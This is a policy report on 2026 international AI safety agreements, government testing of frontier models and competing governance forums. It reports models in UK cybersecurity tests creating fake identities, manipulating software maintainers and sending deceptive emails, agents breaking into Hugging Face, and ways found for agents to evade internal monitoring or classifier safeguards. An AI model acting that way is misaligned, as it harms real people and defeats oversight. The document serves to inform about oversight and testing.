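Official lists of the signatories differ. On the day of the meeting, the Canadian prime minister's office named six countries: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Anadolu Agency's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* reports that the Canadian list also included ten companies and four civil-society groups, and that the office planned to update it. Press reports such as *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* (Nichols, 2026) gave the same numbers of countries and companies.

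The Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), posted on 10 November, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. It lists only nine companies because it leaves out Sakana AI, a Japanese developer. The ministry may have omitted Sakana by mistake, or the company may have changed its mind. The best count for that date is therefore nine governments and nine companies, with Sakana as a possible tenth company.

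Britain said it refused to sign the 2025 Paris summit declaration partly because of how the declaration treated national security. The 2026 text names cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and Britain signed it. That makes Britain's explanation for its 2025 refusal more believable.

Five of the countries behind the Call signed in Paris: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway. Germany, Spain and the European Commission were among those that had not signed by 10 November.

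### The Paris Declaration, clause by clause

The first commitment is to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. Signatories agree to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository, which might hold testing protocols, benchmarks and stress test results. They also want to use an existing international testing network. The accord has no similar commitment. Unlike an auditor's report to Google's board, results published in a common format would help the Kenyan or Norwegian government decide whether to allow a model into its hospitals.

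The second commitment, on responsibility, has developers promise to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. Most already publish such information. Developers also promise mechanisms that can restrict, pause or shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use. Including these earlier stages is useful because the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were part of an internal evaluation, and rules that apply only at release would not have covered them.

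The Paris text requires developers to have the means to stop a model, but unlike the Seoul commitments, it sets no condition under which they must do so.

The text also uses weaker verbs for more difficult subjects. Developers "commit" to disclosure and shutdown mechanisms, but they only "acknowledge" the risk that others will remove a model's safeguards, for example through "abliteration", which is editing an open model's weights so that it no longer refuses harmful requests. The text mentions the benefits of openness alongside this risk, and several signatories, including Mistral and Hugging Face, depend on open models. Developers also only "recognize" the importance of monitoring new capabilities in real time, testing their models rigorously and protecting their own researchers who report problems.

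Governments made two promises of their own in this part of the declaration. They recognised that their laws need to settle who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage that crosses borders. They also committed to secure, confidential channels for employees and others who want to report systemic risks without retaliation. This second promise is among the firmest in the declaration, and governments can keep it without any company's permission.

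The third commitment is to share information about incidents and build early-warning systems. The signatories want to share information about serious cyber and AI control incidents, as well as warning signs that come before serious harm. This could include a case where a model deceived its developer but hurt nobody, which EU law might not require the developer to report. But the signatories only "recognize the value" of stronger reporting arrangements, so a company that doesn't report such a case hasn't broken a promise.

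Other phrases leave similar room.

| Promise | Qualifying phrase | What a signatory could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Support independent evaluation | "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" | Decide that a model isn't risky enough for outsiders to test |
| Support independent evaluation | "consistent with existing practices and arrangements" | Carry on with whatever testing it already allows |
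| Publish findings | "non-sensitive" | Withhold any result it considers sensitive |
| Build a shared repository | "could encompass" | Contribute benchmarks but no stress-test results |
| Comply with safety standards | "established or recognized by competent national authorities" | Do nothing new where no authority has set a standard |
| Shut models down | "within their control" | Leave copies that other people run alone |
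| Cooperate on alerts | "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help" | Explore the idea and decide that it wouldn't |

Some of these qualifications are sensible. A full account of how a model helped a tester design a pathogen would be dangerous to publish, and no developer can switch off a model that other people have downloaded. The clause on independent evaluation is the weakest, because it uses the word "appropriate" twice in one sentence and does not say who decides what is appropriate. In September, five of the governments that signed this clause had asked for mandatory testing.

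The difference probably reflects who was signing. The leaders behind the Call could easily use strong language because the companies they were making requests of weren't signatories, whereas in Paris the companies had to sign the text themselves. A government will often have to choose between strong wording and a company's signature unless it is prepared to legislate.

### The missing limits

The French AI safety group CeSIA criticised the declaration as too weak. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the companies promised shutdown switches and outside testing but did not agree on shared limits on risk.

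An invented example shows why shared limits matter even when companies share their results. Suppose companies A and B use the same test, which measures how much a model improves a novice's chances of completing one step in making a pathogen. A holds back any model that more than doubles those chances, while B holds back only models that raise them more than fivefold. Each finishes a model that triples them. Both publish this result in the same format, as they promised in Paris, so anyone can compare the two. A then holds its model back, but B releases an equally dangerous one, which it would have held back if both companies had agreed to A's limit.

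Macron's post after the meeting is the nearest thing to an answer from the signatories. He described an ambition to make AI a form of progress for everyone, with each participant's commitment guaranteeing safety. That relies on the kind of promise CeSIA thinks is too weak. A better defence is that the declaration starts with common tests, which have to come first because companies can't agree on a limit of "twofold" until they measure the effect in the same way.

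This defence is weaker because the subject isn't new. Ministers in Seoul had already planned shared thresholds, but two and a half years later the Paris signatories set no limit and no date for agreeing on one. Mistral's signature is also a reason for caution, because in June the company still hadn't published the full safety framework it had promised in Seoul.

People who worry about catastrophic risk disagree about the declaration. SaferAI and LawZero, the research organisation Yoshua Bengio founded, support it. They may well share CeSIA's view of what is missing and still prefer a weak common framework to none.

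### The Dumfries House Principles

King Charles brought AI leaders to Dumfries House in Scotland in September, and the Ditchley Foundation then led confidential discussions with them. The foundation published ten principles on 4 December, the day of a reception at Buckingham Palace.

The Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) describes principles under which AI should serve people and the environment, humans should remain accountable for it, and developers should show "prudence at the frontier". AI should also create opportunities in work and education, and people should share its benefits and burdens fairly. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* adds that models should be "safe, honest and transparent by design" and remain under human control.

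It is less clear who has signed. LaCasse, citing the BBC, names Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft among the signatories. Ditchley's announcement mentions only that people from those companies and Amazon helped develop the principles, which does not mean the companies agreed to follow them. OpenAI's George Osborne said the company welcomed the principles, which is also not the same as agreeing to follow them.

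Ditchley states that the aim is "not to prescribe a regulatory system", and Thesis9's *Are the King's 'Machina Carta' AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) confirms that the principles create no laws or penalties. Thesis9 sees them as valuable because people could later quote them back at the companies. At the launch, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said that AI should be a tool for science and progress, not a fully autonomous entity to which people might cede control. If his company later built something that looked autonomous, critics could quote that statement against it.

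Quoting a principle is easier than showing that a company has broken it, though. John Lazar, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, welcomed the principles but said that engineers would have to turn them into practice. He wanted clear accountability at each stage of a system's life, and he wanted people to test and monitor systems and be ready to intervene. Those details would let an outsider say that a company had failed.

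### The texts side by side

| | White House Accord | Paris Declaration | Dumfries House Principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 29 September 2026 | 9 November 2026 | 4 December 2026 |
| Signatories | Trump and six companies | Nine governments and nine companies, or ten with Sakana AI | Companies including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI, by press accounts |
| Dangers named | Cyber, biological and chemical threats; models entering other systems | Cyber and CBRN misuse; misalignment; loss of control | Loss of human control; harm to the environment |
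| Independent testing | Outside auditor checks the company's controls | Outside evaluators "where appropriate" | Not in Ditchley's summary |
| Shutdown | Not among the four layers | Developers must have a mechanism | Only a general principle of human control |
| Incident reporting | Reports go to the board committee | Signatories see value in timely sharing | Not in Ditchley's summary |
| Whistleblowers | Not among the four layers | Governments offer confidential channels | Not in Ditchley's summary |
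| Deadlines | 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027, added later | None | None |
| Enforcement | None; "morally binding" | None | None |

The American government signed the accord but did not join the Paris Declaration, although the two texts name many of the same dangers. Both include cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and a model acting outside its developer's control, though the accord describes the last more narrowly, as unintended access to other systems.

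| Company | Accord | Paris | Dumfries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google, Nvidia | Yes | No | Yes |
| Meta, SpaceX/xAI | Yes | No | Not named |
| Microsoft | No | Yes | Yes |
| Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Mistral AI, Synthesia | No | Yes | Not named |
| Sakana AI | No | Canadian list only | Not named |
| Amazon | No | No | Contributed |

Only Anthropic and OpenAI appear in all three columns. The US government's absence from Paris can't by itself explain why Google and Meta didn't sign, because three other American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, did. Meta had already refused to sign the EU's code of practice, so its absence is less surprising than Google's.

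No Chinese company appears on any of the lists, although three Chinese developers signed the Seoul commitments in 2024. More companies made promises in 2026 than signed any one text, but measured by Chinese participation, the 2026 agreements cover less of the world than the Seoul commitments.

Suppose an agent at a company that signed everything escapes from its test environment and reads files on a hospital's network until an engineer stops it the next day. Under the accord, the first layer of control has failed, the internal team must get it repaired, and the board committee should hear about it. Under the Paris Declaration, the company has kept its promise to have a shutdown mechanism. It has also recognised the value of telling others, but it can choose whom to tell and when. The incident plainly goes against the Dumfries principle of human control, but there is no set consequence. If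 the company were Meta, only the accord would apply. Either way, any deadline for telling the authorities would have to come from a law such as California's or the EU's, and only if the accident met that law's definition.

### What has started?

The Paris signatories did not name anyone to run their repository or alert system, and they set no start date for either, so no signatory can miss a deadline. After the meeting, Britain still planned to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026). That would give the common framework a larger forum that includes the United States and China.

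The accord has moved faster. The task force adopted its charter on 15 October. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force also commissioned a study from the president's science advisers. The study covers cybersecurity and critical infrastructure; biosecurity and other technology with both civilian and military uses; and the control of models. The task force has 120 days, until about 12 February 2027.

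On 3 December the task force met the six companies, and they agreed on the accord's first deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December each company is to form an internal team to monitor safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim to" convene an independent board committee to review compliance.

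These dates make the accord much easier to check than the Paris text, because a company either has an auditor on 31 December or it doesn't. The substance is harder to judge. Companies will hire auditors a month before the minimum standards are due. That makes sense if the auditors help to write the standards, but otherwise they will have little to audit against. The accord also sets no deadline for finishing the audits, so a company could comply by signing a contract in December and receive its first findings a year later.

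The companies had also promised in September to meet regularly to agree on standards and best practices. The December meeting is a start, but it produced a timetable for internal standards, not a common standard for all six companies.

LaCasse calls the new deadlines binding, but Stan reports that the pledges remain voluntary. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) also quotes Semafor calling the accord "nonbinding". Stan and Semafor are more convincing, because LaCasse also writes that it is unknown what, if anything, would happen to a company that missed a deadline.

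## How do governments and companies test models and write rules together?

The six companies that signed the White House accord have until 31 December 2026 to hire outside auditors, but government specialists have been testing some of their models since 2024. Two institutes do most of this testing, and neither can compel a company to hand over a model. The UK AI Security Institute is part of the British science department, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of NIST, the American standards agency.

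### From agreement to result

A joint test starts with a written agreement. Anthropic and OpenAI signed theirs in 2024 with the American institute, now called CAISI. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed on 5 May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that the two older agreements continue on updated terms. CAISI can examine models before and after release, including in classified facilities.

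The developer then gives the testers access, often to a version of the model with its safeguards reduced or removed. If an ordinary model refuses to tell a tester how to make a nerve agent, the tester learns that the safeguards worked once, but not whether the model can give a correct answer. If a version without safeguards gives a useless recipe, a failure of the safeguards would do little harm. But if the recipe is correct, only the safeguards stop the model from giving it to a terrorist, so the testers need to find out how easily those safeguards break.

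Safeguards often include classifiers, separate programs that score requests and answers for danger and block those that score too high. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes giving government testers these scores directly. If a classifier blocked anything above 0.80, a tester might reword a request and see its score fall from 0.97 to 0.85. The request would still be blocked, but the tester would keep going because the score had dropped. Without the scores, the tester would probably give up on that wording. Real attackers don't see the scores, so this testing finds flaws quickly but is less useful for estimating how soon a criminal would find them.

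The company hears about problems first, sometimes through daily contact during the most important stages. The public learns only what the institute or the company decides to publish. In the United States, specialists from other agencies may join the tests and give feedback through a task force on AI and national security. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

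A bad test result can't stop a release under these agreements. NIST describes their purpose as information-sharing and "voluntary product improvements". A company that gets a bad result can fix the problem, wait, or release the model anyway, though its own safety framework may require it to wait.

### What the published tests found

The US and UK AI Safety Institutes published their first joint test in November 2024, on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They tested the model's abilities in biology, hacking and software development, as well as its safeguards, which the American testers routinely got past with publicly known tricks. A month later, the institutes reported that OpenAI's o1 did better on a set of hacking exercises than the models they compared it with. Both reports appeared two to four weeks after the models' release, too late for anyone deciding whether to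 use them on the first day.

In 2025 CAISI found two flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that an attacker could combine to take over a user's session, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. Government testers also found ways around Anthropic's safeguards, which led the company to restructure those safeguards. These cases are the best evidence that joint testing makes products safer. But the public learned of them mainly from the companies, which have a strong incentive to publicize flaws they have already fixed.

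In July 2026, two models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during the British institute's cybersecurity tests, according to Nolan (2026) in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The models created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, tried to manipulate the people who maintain software there, and sent deceptive emails. The institute traced the 19 actions to a few connected behaviours rather than 19 separate incidents. Its researchers still did not fully understand why the models had turned from the test environment to real targets.

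The institute had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off important safeguards. Testers need to do this to measure what a model can do, but it makes the test dangerous. The institute responded by building new network controls and real-time monitoring. It also told the public about its failure, which is a good reason to believe its other reports.

CAISI's most prominent case that summer is harder for outsiders to judge. After the US government restricted Anthropic's newest models in June, the company built a new classifier for Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* reports that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This is the company's account of a government finding, published as it put the model back on sale. Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier blocks more harmless requests during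 ordinary programming.

### The June 2026 executive order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, two months after Anthropic announced what Mythos could do. Under the order, which appears in full in the Executive Office of the President's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026), agencies had 60 days to design a voluntary procedure with three steps:

1. A developer asks the government whether its model is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, using classified tests of the model's hacking ability.
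2. The developer gives the government access for up to 30 days.
3. The developer and the government choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who get the model early so that they can strengthen their defences.

The 30 days come before the trusted partners get the model, which may be some time before the public does. If a company gives its partners a month with the model before releasing it publicly, the public release would come up to two months after the government first saw it.

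The order deals almost entirely with cybersecurity. A model that could design a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not meet the NSA's test, although CAISI could still examine it under its own agreements. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes a continuing shift away from AI safety, in the sense of aligning models with human values, towards protection from threats such as cyberattacks.

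The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a compulsory licence, preclearance or permit. According to *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), by the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, an earlier draft allowed 90 days for review, and Trump rejected it because he feared it would stifle innovation. The Center doubts 30 days is long enough for testers to find serious flaws, agree with the developer on what they mean and see them fixed.

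It also doubts that the agencies are ready. The order puts the Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA in charge of the tests. CISA has lost a third of its staff under Trump, and the Treasury knows about threats to banks but has little wider expertise in AI. The order only requires consultation with the Commerce Department, which includes CAISI, where staff have done more than 40 evaluations.

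The agencies finished the framework by their deadline in early August. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August officials went through the final version with a group of companies, which agreed to it. The White House then declined to publish it, although the order classifies only the hacking tests and the threshold for coverage. In September, Hale (2026) reported in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* that federal agencies faced a lawsuit over the undisclosed framework. It was still secret on 13 October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covers and who has seen it.

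The known details come from people who spoke to reporters. According to Nolan, the framework covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a national security risk, but a person familiar with the briefing said that officials had not clearly defined either condition. Officials want to review models as close to launch as possible. During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment, and the company's employees have limited access to it.

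That last rule addresses a real danger, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed, but it applies for at most 30 days near the end of development, when the company's staff may already have used the model for months.

The framework does not cover open models. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes a lobbyist who said the framework was never the right tool for Chinese models such as Kimi K3, because it relies on the developer's cooperation. American companies that release open models could benefit from avoiding a review, but some of them told Nolan they fear customers will prefer closed models that the government appears to have approved.

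The secrecy also affects allies. Conner asks whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, the British institute could lose early access to American models, which would shrink the most productive partnership in government testing.

### Can the government stop a release after all?

Ten days after signing an order that ruled out licensing, the Trump administration used export controls against Anthropic's newest models. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that this made the whole procedure "voluntary" in name only. It also cites GPT-5.6, which OpenAI launched on 26 June to only a small group of partners at the government's request. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release.

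The Center, a progressive think tank and harsh critic of Trump, concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute reached a similar conclusion and called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". Both are right that a company would take a serious risk by ignoring a request from this administration. But the two cases occurred in one month, before the framework was finished, so they are weak evidence of how the government will treat a company that follows the procedure.

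The order against Anthropic appears to have followed a tip from another company rather than government testing. The Brennan Center writes that the company had apparently told officials about a loophole in the models' safeguards. CAISI's tests played a role later, when the government was deciding whether the models could return. Fortune (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had spent two weeks with Anthropic making sure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests. He could have meant that the loophole was fixed or something much broader, and there is no published standard that other developers could use to find out.

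### Ten governments and one method

Two competent institutes can test the same model and get different results because they allow it different numbers of attempts. Suppose an AI agent has a 20% chance of breaking into a practice network on each attempt. An institute that allows one attempt will report a success rate of 20%. An institute that allows ten independent attempts and counts any success will report 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. Both figures are correct, but a minister who read only the first report would think the model much less dangerous than one who read only the second.

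The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science exists to solve this kind of problem. Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the United States founded it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. China is not a member.

The network has run three joint exercises that it has described in public:

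| Published | Subject | What the members learned |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | A pilot on one model | Differences in method change results |
| February 2025 | Whether models follow safety rules in different languages | Safeguards tend to be somewhat weaker outside English |
| July 2025 | AI agents, including their hacking ability | Results depend on settings such as the number of attempts |

In its pilot exercise, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes ran the same model on two testing platforms, Moonshot and Inspect, and recorded each member's choices so the others could compare them. The network published lessons about how to test, not about whether the model was safe. Singapore, Japan and the UK led the second exercise, described in the network's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). This exercise matters most to countries such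 as Kenya, whose citizens may use a model in a language its developer barely tested.

UK AISI lists nine participants in the third exercise, with the United States the only founding member missing. The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the hacking tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). That experience is useful to the AI Office because it also enforces the AI Act's rules for frontier models.

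It can be useful for institutes to duplicate each other's work. Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025), in *Network architecture for global AI policy*, argue that overlapping efforts create natural experiments that show which approaches work better. If only one institute had run the pilot, nobody would have seen how much its choices affected the answer.

Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation* reports that the network took its new name at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, where Britain became its coordinator. The new name drops the word "safety", as the British and American institutes had already done with theirs. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* states that the purpose of shared testing is to build trust and "support confident adoption".

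An exercise on whether agents can hack is safety research whatever the network calls itself, and a neutral name may make it easier for the Trump administration to stay. But a network devoted to measurement has no obvious reason to take up the question ministers raised in Seoul in 2024 of how much danger is too much. Its recent output is technical. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), issued in July, is a guide to choosing and running automated tests. The network is making it more likely that a test for extreme dangers will mean the same thing in Tokyo and London, but its members have not agreed on what result should keep a model off the market.

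### Rules drafted with the companies

The EU invited companies to help write the detail of a binding law, the AI Act. The Act contains little guidance on how developers should assess and reduce systemic risks, a gap that technical standards would normally fill. Brian Tse, who works on AI safety, warned at a July 2025 panel that formal standards typically take four to five years (Digital Watch, *From principles to practice*, 2025). The Act's duties were due to begin less than a month later.

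The Act therefore provided for a stopgap, the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Thirteen independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio, led the drafting from September 2024. About 1,000 participants from companies, universities, civil society and the creative industries could comment. The experts published drafts in November, December and March, and the final text came out on 10 July 2025, ten weeks late.

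The drafts became shorter and narrower. The first draft listed six kinds of systemic risk, including large-scale discrimination and the use of AI to automate AI research. By the third draft, companies had to examine four: cyberattacks, CBRN weapons, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Discrimination became one of the broader concerns that companies should consider when looking for further risks. The number of commitments fell from 18 in the third draft to 12 in the final text. Ten of those 12 concern safety and security and apply only to the most capable models.

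The Code kept some demanding requirements. A company must give the AI Office a report on a model's risks before release and bring in independent outside evaluators. It can skip the evaluators if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it has searched properly and found nobody qualified. The Code also sets reporting deadlines, which the Act lacks. Companies have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious security breach such as stolen model weights, ten for a death and 15 for most other serious harm.

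By August 2025, more than two dozen companies had signed the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the EU AI Act. No major Chinese developer signed.

Companies can choose whether to sign the Code, but they must comply with the Act either way. A signatory can use the Code to show the European Commission that it complies. Meta, which did not sign, must prove this by other means and can expect more questions. The Commission may also take a company's commitments into account when it sets a fine. Signing doesn't guarantee that a company is within the law, however, and a signatory that ignores the Code loses its simplest way to show compliance. This legal backing makes the Code much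 stronger than the summit pledges, although both are voluntary.

The companies did not write the rules themselves, and the final text goes beyond what most of them had done before. But the Commission badly wanted them to sign, which gave every large developer some leverage over the drafts. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, complained in 2025 that model developers had been invited to special workshops with the drafters while most other participants had far less access.

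The companies also brought knowledge that officials lacked. Only developers know, for instance, how long before release a model is stable enough to test. Their involvement will matter again when the Code changes. Juha Heikkilä, a Commission adviser who spoke on the same panel as Tse, called the Code's flexibility an advantage. Officials can update it quickly to address new dangers, but frequent updates also give companies more chances to ask for lighter terms.

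### Assessors inside the companies

Government testers usually see a finished or nearly finished model, so they learn little about how a company behaves while building it. In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outsiders observe that work from inside the companies.

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had given six staff members of METR access similar to that of its own employees. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), it compared them to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

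OpenAI followed in mid-November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

OpenAI earlier gave this kind of access to two researchers, from METR and Redwood Research, who spent three weeks testing the system it used to monitor its internal AI agents. METR reported in October that they had found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring. When the tests began, OpenAI did not monitor reinforcement learning runs, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. It now monitors all such runs for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. Tests of a finished model could not have found this gap, because it was in the company's procedures.

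Bank examiners have more power than METR has at Anthropic or OpenAI. A bank can't choose its examiner, limit the inspection or end it, and the regulator can order the bank to change. The AI companies can do all three, and METR can't order them to change anything. Its main power is to publish, so the rules on redaction matter a great deal. A company has good reason to remove instructions for defeating its security, but the same passage might be the only proof that the security is bad. Readers can't tell whether a redacted paragraph described a danger or was merely embarrassing to the company. The assessors could reduce this problem by stating how much a company removed and whether the cuts weaken their conclusions.

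### Does it matter that testing is voluntary?

The arrangements differ most in what happens when a company would rather not cooperate.

| Arrangement | Can a company refuse? | Who sees the results | Can a bad result stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK and US institutes | Yes | The company and the government; the public sees a selection | No |
| June 2026 US framework | Yes, on paper | The company and the government | Not under the order, but export controls can |
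| EU Code of Practice | Yes, but the AI Act's duties remain | The company and the AI Office | The Commission can restrict the model under the Act |
| Embedded assessors | Yes | The company and the assessor; the public sees a redacted report | No |

Voluntary testing can still put pressure on a company that refuses, as long as others can see that it refused. Suppose four companies have models with risk scores of 2, 4, 6 and 8, where 8 is the most dangerous, and customers assume that any untested model has the average score of the untested group. That average is 5 at first, so the companies with scores of 2 and 4 gain by publishing their results. The average for the remaining two models is then 7, so the company with a score of 6 publishes as well. Only the model with a score of 8 remains untested, and customers can infer that it is the most dangerous.

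This depends on customers trusting the tests and knowing who has taken part. If participation is secret, the company with the score of 8 looks no different from the others and risks nothing by staying away. The US framework currently has this problem because the White House has published neither its terms nor a list of the models that companies have submitted. The British institute's account of its July tests, which named both models and included the institute's own mistakes, comes much closer to meeting these conditions. The US government could create some of the same pressure without revealing any classified tests by publishing the name of each submitted model and the date its review ends.

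## Which international bodies compete to set the rules?

The government institutes that test frontier models have no authority to decide which results should keep a model off the market. Governments could decide this together, but they have at least six international forums for doing so and disagree about which should lead.

| Forum | Members | Mandate | Output so far | Main sponsor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
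| G7 | Seven rich democracies, with the EU taking part | Political coordination | Hiroshima code of conduct (2023); talks on access and common standards (2026) | Whoever holds the presidency: France in 2026, the United States in 2027 |
| OECD | 38 mostly rich democracies | Research, principles, monitoring | AI principles (2019); companies' reports under the Hiroshima code | Its members, and the G7 for the Hiroshima work |
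| UN scientific panel | 40 experts from all five UN regions | Assess the evidence, for three years | Preliminary report, July 2026 | UN General Assembly |
| UN Global Dialogue | All 193 UN members | Discussion | One session in Geneva, with another in New York in May 2027 | UN General Assembly |
| Council of Europe convention | Open to the Council's 46 members, the EU and other countries | Protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law | A treaty, open for signature since September 2024 | Council of Europe |
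| World AI Cooperation Organization | 29 founders; at least 36 signatories by 31 July 2026 | Promote cooperation and global governance | A founding agreement | China |

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation separate from the EU. Its *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) is the only text in the table that places legal duties on how countries use AI. It takes effect once five countries have ratified it, and binds the countries that ratify it. Its reach over frontier models is limited because it excludes defence, mostly excludes research on systems that aren't yet available for use, and lets countries exempt national security. Each country also chooses how to apply it to private companies.

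The UN has the widest membership but little power. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) notes that the UN's scientific panel has three years to work, but the General Assembly has authorised only one more meeting of the UN's dialogue. The panel's co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, declined to recommend policies because they thought this would politicise the evidence. The evidence is politically sensitive even without recommendations. The panel found that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, China has about 15%, and all other countries share the remaining 10% or so.

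The OECD does the more technical work. It updated its reporting format for the Hiroshima code in May 2026, but the G7 leaders didn't mention the Hiroshima process in their texts a month later.

China's organisation is the newest. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and governments signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial* (2026) describes it as an independent intergovernmental body, headquartered in Shanghai, that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. But it operates outside the UN system (Caixin Global, 2026). The founders include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and Ethiopia. No Western country signed, according to The Decoder. Seven more countries, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, signed on 31 July (Fudan University, 2026).

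Reports from that July about Chinese AI partnerships with 28 nations most likely refer to this organisation. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) lists China and 28 other countries as founders, and neither Xinhua nor the foreign ministry mentions separate agreements. So 28 governments agreed to join a body that China proposed, but they did not adopt China's AI rules. The published descriptions of the agreement contain no rules for developers.

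### Overlap without a hierarchy

Political scientists use the term "regime complex" for a set of overlapping international bodies that work on one issue, with none in overall charge. Raustiala and Victor introduced the term in *The Regime Complex for Plant Genetic Resources* (2004), a study of who owns seeds and genes. Separate bodies for trade, farming, conservation and patents all dealt with that question, and none could overrule the others.

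Regime complexes allow forum shopping, in which a government takes an issue to whichever body is most likely to give it the result it wants. In the 1980s, the United States, Europe and Japan wanted stronger international protection for patents and copyright, but developing countries resisted in the UN agency responsible. So the rich countries moved the subject into trade negotiations, where they could tie it to access to their markets, and got their agreement in 1994.

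Weaker parties can also move negotiations elsewhere. When talks on landmines in a UN weapons forum produced only modest limits, Canada and other willing governments negotiated a full ban outside it in 1997. They reached agreement quickly, but the United States, Russia and China never joined the treaty.

A government can also found a new body. Morse and Keohane call this "competitive regime creation" in *Contested Multilateralism* (2014) when the founders mean to challenge an existing institution. Founding a body takes more effort than changing forums, but the founder gets to write the mandate and choose where it is based.

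To show that forum shopping is happening, we need to see a government fail, or expect to fail, in one forum and then take the same issue to another. Having many forums doesn't prove this. The summer of 2026 is a good test, because a sudden American decision gave most of the world's governments the same problem.

### The order of 12 June

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went to a few partners for defensive cybersecurity work.

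Three days later, the company received a letter from the US Commerce Department. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to cut off access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. An export control could apply to a foreign engineer in San Francisco because American law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's country (a "deemed export"). Anthropic couldn't check its customers' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everybody.

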